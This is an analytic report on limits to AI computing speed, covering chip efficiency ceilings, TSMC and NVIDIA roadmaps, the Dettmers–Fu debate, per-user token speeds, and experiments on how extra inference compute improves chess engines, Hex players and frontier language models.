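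| 4 bits | no 4-bit circuits | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240-fold |

Chips have achieved only a factor of 1.6 of the possible efficiency gain at 16 bits, and 3.4 at 8 bits. If efficiency resumed its long-run growth of 40% a year, 16-bit arithmetic would reach the limit in about 14 years. If it kept growing at about 12% a year, as it has since the H100, it would take over 40 years.

A rack that reached the limit could perform about 1.5 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second while drawing the same 180 kilowatts as today's rack. This is far above most estimates of the brain's computing speed, but below the highest.

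### Chipmakers' plans to 2029

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, scheduled volume production of its N2 generation for late 2025 and plans to start making the next full generation, A14, in 2028. TSMC says A14 will run up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. It will also fit over 20% more logic into the same area.

If clock rates rose 15% every three years, they would take 15 years to double. A 30% cut in power over the same three years means 43% more operations per joule, or about 13% a year. That is a third of the growth rate Rahman found for past accelerators, so for the trend to continue, most of the improvement would have to come from chip design, lower-precision numbers and packaging.

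The минor steps on the roadmap offer even smaller gains. TSMC (2026) expects N2U, an improved version of N2 due in 2028, to use 8% to 10% less power. A12, due in 2029, will deliver power through the back of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that another generation, A16, has been delayed to 2027. TSMC has no plans through 2029 to use High-NA lithography, the newest equipment for printing finer features.

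Packaging is advancing faster. According to Semicon Leaders Asia, TSMC expects to offer packages in 2029 with over 14 times the area of the largest chip its machines can print, and wafer-sized systems with 40 times that area. It also plans to stack one A14 chip on another.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that NVIDIA intends to update its GPUs every year and introduce a new design about every two years. Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Rubin Ultra places its chips side by side, while Feynman will stack them, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). TSMC will make Feynman with the delayed A16 process, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026).

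SK Hynix has previewed a next-generation high-bandwidth memory stack that holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 4 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026). Its bandwidth is about 1.7 times that of each of the eight stacks on a Rubin chip.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods of running models with numbers stored in fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

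Dettmers begins with the difficulty of moving data. A processor has to bring information together from distant places before it can combine it, and smaller transistors improve the combining much more quickly than the moving. For example, a chip's three levels of cache (small on-chip memories) use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther from the circuits that need the data. Dettmers thinks engineers could easily build a chip with 10 exaflops (10^19 FLOP/s) of arithmetic, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

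Figures from Ho and colleagues support this part of the argument. A 16-bit operation on a recent chip uses about 0.15 picojoules. Sending a 16-bit number across the chip uses nearly 10 picojoules, and fetching it from outside memory uses about 80, which is about as much energy as 500 operations. At that rate, running Rubin's memory at full speed would use around 770 of the chip's 1,800 watts, although Rubin's memory is newer and probably needs less.

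Dettmers then argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he says, NVIDIA has added features that can each provide only a one-time gain: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, circuits that move data in the background, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks any further change to number formats will trade memory against speed. Better racks and data centers can still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

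He then argued that each equal improvement in an AI model takes a multiple of the computation the previous one took. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could cover this with roughly steady spending, but without better GPUs, their costs grow exponentially. He therefore gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who also works for the cloud company Together AI, answered a week later. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a model often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their abilities showed little of what the newest chips could do.

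In a January 2026 debate on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. This matters because good kernels are hard to write, and without them some of the chip's capacity often goes unused.

Not all of the unused capacity implied by Fu's percentages can be turned into speed. Training that runs at 20% of peak speed could become at most five times as fast, and nobody reaches 100%. When a model is running, the chip's arithmetic circuits are often idle, as Dettmers complains, because they are waiting for data from memory. Better kernels can't raise memory bandwidth above its rated limit.

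But programs often fall short of the rated bandwidth too. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPUs answering a single user at top speed run far below the limit set by bandwidth, because starting and coordinating many kernels takes too long. Programmers can reduce those delays. But SemiAnalysis also finds that while bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, memory latency, the wait before the first data arrives, hasn't improved at all, which is a bad sign for serial speed.

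### What happened in 2026

Rubin was the first big test. In January, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) predicted that most existing programs would run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on a Rubin rack as on a rack of the previous generation, GB300. Measurements published in July were near the top of that range or above it. Ibarra and colleagues found that, with the DeepSeek-R1 model, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200.

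Dettmers's claim doesn't hold even after accounting for cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, against $2.36 for a GB300. They put Rubin's bandwidth at 2.8 times the GB300's, so it provides about 85% more bandwidth per dollar. At the 19.2 terabytes per second that NVIDIA now specifies for Rubin, the gain is about 60%. Dettmers's date of 2018 is hard to defend for arithmetic, which has kept getting cheaper. It fits bandwidth better, since bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year up to 2025, but Rubin improved that measure substantially.

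His argument about where the gains come from is stronger. Del Sozzo and colleagues also describe specialization as a way to keep improving "at least temporarily". Two of Rubin's new features fit his description. One stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, which 512 weights share. That would shrink Kimi K3 from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. The saving is useful but can't be repeated many times. The other feature speeds up arithmetic by discarding two of every four intermediate results, and NVIDIA hasn't published how much this reduces accuracy.

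Results from that year also supported Fu. CoreWeave reports that its first results on GB200 racks, the predecessor to the GB300, improved substantially over several months as engineers tuned the software. NVIDIA's best-known claim for Rubin is a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt at 150 tokens per second, compared with a GB200 running 2025 software. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, the gain at that speed is between two- and fourfold. A year of better software and a modest hardware upgrade had therefore already improved the older generation by a factor of at least 2.5.

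According to IT Brief New Zealand, NVIDIA says its GB300 racks produce up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as its 2022 generation, Hopper, when running the DeepSeek V4 Pro model. The number of 16-bit operations per joule rose by only about 50% from the H100 to the B300, so most of the difference must come from using numbers with fewer bits, faster links between chips and better software.

Dettmers's deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so part of his forecast is still open. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, but better software could explain that just as well as better hardware could. He is right that system-level gains have limits. Once software uses most of a chip's capacity and numbers have been cut to three or four bits, further progress has to come from the silicon itself, and TSMC's roadmap shows little improvement there.

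### Ways around the ceiling

Physics allows more efficient computing than the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated. An operation that required thirty erasures at Landauer's minimum would take 9 × 10^-20 joules, which would allow about 2,500 times as many operations per joule as they estimated. Making operations reliable would reduce that gain by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest of the gap exists because Ho and colleagues assumed that chips, like today's, keep memory separate from logic, represent information as electric charge, work digitally and erase bits as they go. Engineers have tried to change each of these features.

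Stacked memory is the most successful way of bringing data closer to the processor without giving up any of those assumptions, and every leading AI chip already uses it. Stacked processors are next, with Feynman. Heat limits the height of the stack, but cost can quickly become the tighter limit, as the current memory shortage shows.

Computing inside memory goes further by putting arithmetic circuits among the memory cells, so that much of the data never leaves the chip. Samsung and SK Hynix have both built such chips. Patel and Singh consider this the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, but expect it to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. These chips are hard to manufacture because the processes for making dense memory cells are bad at making fast logic.

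Wafer-sized chips are also on sale. Manufacturers normally cut each silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but the American company Cerebras leaves it in one piece, so data can travel between distant circuits without leaving the silicon. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of very fast on-chip memory. That is a lot for a single piece of silicon, but storing the weights of a large model such as Kimi K3 at 4 bits each would take more than 30 wafers.

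Photonics is established for communication. TSMC's new optical connection sits inside the chip package, and Semicon Leaders Asia reports that it doubles power efficiency and cuts delay tenfold compared with plug-in optics. Production was due to begin in 2026. Doing arithmetic with light is much harder, because light is difficult to store and converting signals between light and electricity uses energy. Patel and Singh judge that photonic computing isn't ready for the largest models.

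Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and do work only when a spike arrives, which saves energy if most of the network is silent most of the time. An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token, so it would gain little from such a chip unless it were redesigned. Models like Kimi K3, which activate only a few of their experts at a time, already get part of the benefit on ordinary chips.

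Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could go below Landauer's limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps it can undo, so in principle it needn't erase anything. According to Lloyd, researchers have built electronic circuits based on this idea that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones.

The drawback of reversible circuits is that they are slower, because they save energy by moving charge slowly and recovering it afterward. In a simple circuit, taking ten times as long cuts the energy lost per operation to about a tenth, so each circuit uses about a hundredth of the power. A designer could then run a hundred times as many circuits on the same electricity and get ten times the total throughput, but every serial step would still take ten times as long.

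Such a machine is physically possible, but it would need a hundred times as much silicon. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. At those prices, hardly anyone would buy a hundred times as much silicon to save on electricity.

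## How fast one machine can run a language model

A speed superintelligence needs serial speed. A language model generates its tokens one after another, so tokens per second in a single stream of text is a good measure of serial speed.

### The bandwidth ceiling

To produce a token, a machine has to read every weight that the token uses, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

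A model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 35 gigabytes. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second, about as fast as NVIDIA's B300, can read all the weights in 4.4 milliseconds. It has to read them for every token, so it generates about 230 tokens per second. The arithmetic hardly affects this speed. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 140 billion operations. A B300 could finish them in 10 microseconds at its peak 4-bit rate, less than 1/400 of the time it takes to read the weights.

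The same model could generate at most about 550 tokens per second on a Rubin chip, which NVIDIA specifies at 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Longer texts lower this maximum because the chip has to read a larger KV cache for each token. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B's KV cache is 43 gigabytes, which would more than double the data read per token and cut the B300's maximum to about 100 tokens per second.

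Models that use only a few of their experts at a time read much less data per token for their size. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights, but SemiAnalysis estimates that it reads only about 21 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, which is less than the 70-billion-weight model reads.

The chip can also use each weight it reads for many users at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the largest group it can serve without slowing anyone down:

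b = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, C is operations per second and B is bandwidth. For the B300 and 4-bit weights, b is about 440. In practice, b is smaller because each user adds a separate KV cache. Even so, an owner who reserves the chip for one fast stream gives up most of the text it could produce.

### Spreading a model over several chips

Two chips can each hold half of every layer of a model and read their halves at the same time, which doubles the bandwidth. But each chip then has only part of the layer's result, so the chips must exchange and add up these parts, in a step called an all-reduce, before the next layer can start. *SiFAR* (2026) counts two all-reduces per layer, while Erdil assumes four when there are many chips.

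Erdil's simplest model of the time per token adds up the two delays:

time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B)

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, h the time for one message between neighboring chips (about a microsecond), N the number of chips and W the size of the weights in bytes. The square root appears because engineers can cut each grid of weights in both directions, so only about √N chips take part in each exchange. With more chips, reading the weights takes less time but the exchanges take longer.

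The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, at 16 bits per weight on H100 chips. The first row is hypothetical, since one H100 can't hold the whole model.

| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 42 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower, even for an owner with unlimited money. (With very many chips, engineers would arrange the exchanges differently, so the decline would be gentler than the formula suggests.)

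For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

3 × (L × r × h)^(2/3) × (W ÷ B)^(1/3)

Eight times the memory bandwidth would therefore only double the top speed, while sending messages eight times as fast would quadruple it. This is a problem for relying on better hardware, because bandwidth is what chipmakers have been improving.

The formula also implies that the time per token grows with the square root of a model's size, so a model 100 times as large takes 10 times as long per token. This assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly has in models that use all their weights for every token. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. Their best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger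 two.

Erdil's full model also includes fixed delays. Starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds with NVIDIA's standard software, and launching each piece of computation takes about 4 microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, which needs 320 exchanges per token, these delays total 3.5 milliseconds per token, so it would generate fewer than 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory.

In the full model, Llama 3 70B with 8 bits per weight has a top speed of 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. From the A100 to the H100, bandwidth rose by 64% but top speed rose by only 15%. Erdil estimates that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% with each generation. If a generation lasts two years, that speed takes about six years to double.

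Speculative decoding is a software technique that gets around part of the problem. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This preserves the large model's probabilities, so the text is no worse. If the small model proposes five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, Erdil's formula gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. The overall speedup is less than 3.4 times because the small model also takes time to run. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token.

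### NVIDIA's higher estimate

Sankaralingam is more optimistic in *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides from NVIDIA. The slides present LIMINAL, a model that calculates how fast a given set of chips could generate text. For each layer, LIMINAL combines the amount of arithmetic, the bytes read and the number of exchanges between chips with the chips' peak speed, their bandwidth and the delay of each exchange. The figures below are tokens per second for one user, on chips that are joined by a fast switch and use HBM3, the same generation of memory as the H100.

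| Model | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 780 |
| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | doesn't fit | 2,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 | 5,000 |

Using 16 times as many chips makes the largest Llama almost 10 times as fast, but GPT-OSS only 1.6 times as fast. GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion weights per token, so the chips have little reading from memory to share, and exchanging data with each other soon takes most of the time. The 128 chips in the right-hand column are also hard to call a single computer, since they would fill nearly two of NVIDIA's racks.

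Erdil's top speed for Llama 405B is 122 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding. Most of the gap between that and LIMINAL's 780 probably comes from the exchange delay. Erdil uses the delay in NVIDIA's ordinary software, while Sankaralingam assumes a well-tuned system. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) identifies this delay as a crucial bottleneck for long texts with few users, and *flash-comm* (2026) tests a faster exchange method on eight B300s.

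Sankaralingam concludes that established technology can reach 5,000 tokens per second per user. Faster memory could double or triple a model's speed, but after that the exchange delays become the main limit. Reaching 50,000 or 100,000 tokens per second would take new algorithms as well as more flexible hardware.

### What machines achieve

Both models describe well-run machines. Chen (2026) measured ordinary ones in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. The tests ran three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four kinds of NVIDIA chip, for a single user and with mostly default software. In the main test, the cheap L4 reached 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but generated only about four times as many tokens per second, 67 against 16.

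Chen blames the gap between actual speed and the bandwidth limit on the time the ordinary processor takes to launch each of the many kernels in a pass through the model. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, which records the kernel sequence once and then replays it. The H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times, as Chen had predicted. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its bandwidth limit, so most of the gap must have other causes.

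According to SemiAnalysis, one cause of delay is that each kernel often writes intermediate results to memory for the next kernel to read back. A program called TileRT avoids this by generating tokens in a single, continuously running kernel. On eight B200 chips, it ran GLM-5 at 494 tokens per second with 8-bit weights. The best conventional system reached 136 tokens per second at 8 bits and 256 at 4 bits. TileRT's speed is still only about a third of the limit set by memory bandwidth, roughly 1,500 tokens per second at 8 bits.

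Better software thus more than tripled serial speed at the same precision, without a new chip. However, engineers have to rebuild much of TileRT for each type of model, and it serves only one user per machine. Conventional systems also produce much less in total when they serve each user faster. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

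### Speeds for sale in 2026

Companies now charge extra for speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast at six times the price, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps dated notes on model speeds. By November, fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 offered up to 2.5 times the speed for only double the price, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

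Larger speed gains come from machines that keep the weights in on-chip memory. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model on the same kind of hardware, exceeds 1,200 tokens per second. When Willison asked Codex-Spark and the full-size GPT-5.3-Codex to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the full-size model was much slower, but its pelican was "a lot better".

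Cerebras's wafers run models far below the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. SemiAnalysis puts each wafer's bandwidth at 21,000 terabytes per second, enough in principle to read the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 70B 150,000 times per second. According to Willison's notes, Cerebras ran that model at 450 tokens per second in August 2024 and 2,000 two months later. On such a machine, the steps between reads take up nearly all the time, so more bandwidth would barely help.

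On-chip memory also takes up a lot of silicon. *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can’t Yet Solve* lists 500 megabytes per chip for the Groq 3, so the 35-gigabyte model from the first example would need 70 chips. The startup d-Matrix instead stacks ordinary memory under its processors. HotHardware reports that the company claims to run Kimi K3 at 785 tokens per second for each of 32 users, which would be remarkably fast for such a large model.

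The fastest product in Willison's notes comes from the Canadian startup Taalas, which builds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the chip. The chip generates 17,000 tokens per second, more than nine times what Cerebras offered for the same model in 2024. But it runs only that model, which was a year and a half old when the product appeared.

An owner with many separate tasks may get more done with slower agents. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, simulated many AI agents sharing one eight-chip server, with no person waiting for any of them. With long texts, the server produced 5,130 tokens per second in total with no limit on response times, and 2,050 under the strictest limit on how long each request waited for its first token. However, a single long chain of reasoning finishes sooner only if its own stream is faster.

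### Compared with human speech, reading and thought

*SiFAR* cites a human reading speed of about 4 to 7 tokens per second. A typical speaking speed is 150 words per minute, or about 3.3 tokens per second. The table converts several of the speeds above into multiples of these human speeds.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (implied by OpenAI's figures) | 54 | 16 | 8 to 13 |
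| GLM-5 with TileRT, eight B200 chips | 494 | 150 | 70 to 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 225 | 110 to 190 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 360 | 170 to 300 |
| Sankaralingam's limit for established technology | 5,000 | 1,500 | 710 to 1,250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 5,100 | 2,400 to 4,300 |

At 750 tokens per second, a model writes as much in nine hours as a person would say by talking nonstop for a 2,000-hour working year.

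Thought is harder to convert because it has no agreed rate in tokens. People do much of their thinking without words, and a short remark can follow minutes of silent work. A model may also have to write out steps that a person skips. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a puzzle takes about 13 seconds at 750 tokens per second, so a person who sees the answer in five seconds is still faster.

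The comparison can also understate a machine's lead. A model processes its prompt in parallel, so it reads much faster than it writes. Lian and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic speed of an A100, a chip from 2020, would allow a model with 7 billion weights to process on the order of 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the model would read a novel in about 12 seconds.

Times for whole tasks are a better guide, but few are available. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own tests on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Ultrafast mode finished tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, with no loss of quality. That is well short of 14 times, as Amdahl's law would predict if part of each task doesn't involve generating tokens. If token generation really was 14 times as fast, the other work took about 12% of the original time. No chip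 could then make these tasks more than about nine times as fast without speeding up that work too.

Ultrafast also answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds per question. Many people would need longer than that just to read and understand one. Claude Fable 5 reached comparable accuracy in 78 hours, or nearly two minutes per question. Machines can therefore already answer hard written questions well, and far faster than humans. But a speed superintelligence would have to do everything a human mind can do, and answering such questions is only a narrow part of that.

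### Whether serial speed can rise much further

Some people doubt that AI will ever think thousands of times faster than a person. Clock rates have barely risen in 20 years, and most new computing power is parallel. Developers have also tended to use better hardware to run larger models, which are slower. Erdil's formula partly supports this doubt, since speed rises only with the cube root of bandwidth once a model is spread over the best number of chips.

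The writer Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that present systems are far from any physical limit, and that nothing in nature restricts AI to the speed of human thought. He starts from a Cerebras demonstration in which Llama 70B finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to go faster and guesses that together they could cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup.

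About half the ideas on Gwern's list involve hardware: higher clock rates with extreme cooling, more specialized chips, weights built into the silicon, and computing with light. The others would change the model or the task, for example by training a model to reason in fewer words, merging several layers into one wide layer, or designing a programming language in which a whole program takes only a few tokens.

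Taalas's chip is good evidence for one item on the list, but others are much more speculative. For example, Gwern imagines circuits running at 100 billion cycles per second, about 16 times the peak of Intel's fastest desktop chip. The gains also may not multiply, because a model that developers have shrunk and simplified many times may no longer be able to do the task. Gwern suggests running ten copies and picking the best result, but that helps only if at least one copy gets it right. Building weights into silicon is also much harder for the best models. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the Llama model on Taalas's chip, so it would need far more silicon, and probably many chips that have to exchange results.

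Diffusion models avoid generating tokens one by one. They start with a block of meaningless or blank text and fill in many tokens in each of several passes, so each reading of the weights produces more text. Willison measured Google's DiffusionGemma at 500 tokens per second or more on an ordinary NVIDIA service. This method weakens the doubt about serial speed because it turns some of the serial work into parallel work, which hardware is good at. But the improvement comes from a new kind of model, so existing models can't gain it just by moving to a better machine.

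Gwern also argues that speed can substitute for intelligence, especially in a contest. A trading program can win most trades by being a nanosecond faster than its rivals, and a robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape its opponent is forming. In both cases the winning move is simple once the information arrives, which isn't true of designing a drug or proving a theorem.

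## Experiments that give a program more computing time

A processor that is twice as fast lets a program do twice as much work before a deadline. Giving the program twice as long on the old processor has the same effect, so researchers can test today how a program would perform on a much faster machine.

Experiments on language models usually limit the number of tokens rather than the time. GPT-5.6 Sol writes 54 tokens per second at its standard speed, so it takes 51 hours to write 10 million tokens. Its Ultrafast mode writes 750 tokens per second, which reduces the time to less than four hours.

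### Chess

Chess engines are rated in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. *Time odds matches* (rebel13.nl) reports tests from 2021 in which 11 engines each played a copy of themselves that had twice as much computing time. The table shows how many points four of them gained from the extra time.

| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
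|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Over the four doublings, Fruit gained 471 points and Stockfish 14 only 112. Most of the engines gained less from the later doublings than from the first. The strongest engines play so well that a copy with more time finds few mistakes to exploit. In games between a copy with 16 seconds per move and a copy with 8, Stockfish 14 drew 89% of the time and Fruit 44%.

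These results come from engines playing themselves, so the gains against other opponents might differ. Blass (2026) says in a computer chess forum discussion, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that doubling the speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost nothing to the top engines, but gives no measurements. The 2021 tests still showed some room for improvement, since Stockfish 14 scored 67% against a copy of itself when it had 16 times as much time as the copy.

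Engines get much more out of extra computation than a complete search would, because they skip most continuations. On 20 processor cores, Stockfish 14 searched about 37 moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), compared with 29 on one core. Each extra move therefore multiplied the work by at most 1.4, compared with about 30 for a complete search. Better software also makes engines stronger. Stockfish 14 rates about 1,000 points above Fruit, more than twice what Fruit gained from 16 times as much computing time.

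### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex was chosen because changing the size of the board changes the difficulty. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible sequences of moves before each turn.

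For players between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice as much as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew a number of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. Extra computation might therefore just let a player consider more strategies, though Jones says the similarity could be a coincidence.

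Jones then kept the trained networks fixed and varied how many positions they searched during play, from 1 to 512. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew. For a given strength, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search, and searching ten times as fast could replace about seven times as much training. This helps a single computer, because training a large model takes a cluster but the search runs on the machine that plays.

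The gains stop at perfect play, and reaching it takes about seven times as much training computation for each step up in board size. A machine seven times as fast could therefore master a board only one size larger in the same time. Neumann and Gros found similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

### Language models with larger budgets

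*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Snell and colleagues found that a smaller language model could beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems if it used its extra thinking time well. Since then, models have learned to work on a single task for millions of tokens.

The broadest recent test is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When its context window was filling up, a model summarized its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and on most tests the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

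The table shows the average gain from raising each test's usual budget to a larger one. The gain per tenfold increase assumes that scores rise steadily between the two budgets.

| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Where scores level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Earlier for the two oldest models; most newer ones keep improving for longer |
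| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | Below 5 million for most models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | Not by 10 million for any model |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | By 30 million for some models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | Below 16,000 for all models |

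The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Performance on both software tests improves more when the budget is increased from a lower level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

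Cybersecurity shows some of the steadiest gains. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on such tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

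AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested longer tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. No model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

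AISI also measures the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long they take a skilled human. The leading models could handle cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times as much computation let them handle tasks seven times as long.

Newer models generally gain more from large amounts of computing time than older ones do. On the 32-step attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview kept improving until it had completed most of the steps. How much a faster processor helps therefore depends on the model running on it.

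Many failed attempts wouldn't have succeeded on a faster machine. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. In one version of the experiment, the model was told after each submission whether it was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, 99% of the failures still ended in repetition and only 1% ran out of tokens, so a faster chip would have made the models repeat themselves sooner. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failures ran out of tokens, so more speed might have helped there.

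### One long attempt or many short ones

Ten chips can make ten attempts at a problem at once. A chip ten times as fast can make those attempts one after another in the same time, or spend all that time on one long attempt. If it has enough memory, the faster chip can therefore do anything the ten slower ones can. It can also do more if some problems need a long chain of steps.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important problems require steps that must be done in order. In their Sudoku example, several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but extra people hardly help with a hard one, because each number depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles can take as much total work as solving one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

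Formally, a problem of size N is parallel if a number of processors that grows no faster than some fixed power of N can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of log N. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Most theorists believe that some problems with efficient solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

One likely example is Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes repeatedly according to eight simple rules. No one knows a general shortcut for finding the thousandth row, so a computer has to work out the 999 before it. Liu and colleagues also give the examples of simulating many colliding particles, making a series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions step by step.

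A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing the next token. Writing out its reasoning gets around this limit, because each new token can build on the previous ones. Liu and colleagues prove that extra passes in a diffusion model don't have the same benefit. This weakens the case for diffusion models as a substitute for serial speed, though the proof doesn't cover outputs that become more complex as the problem grows.

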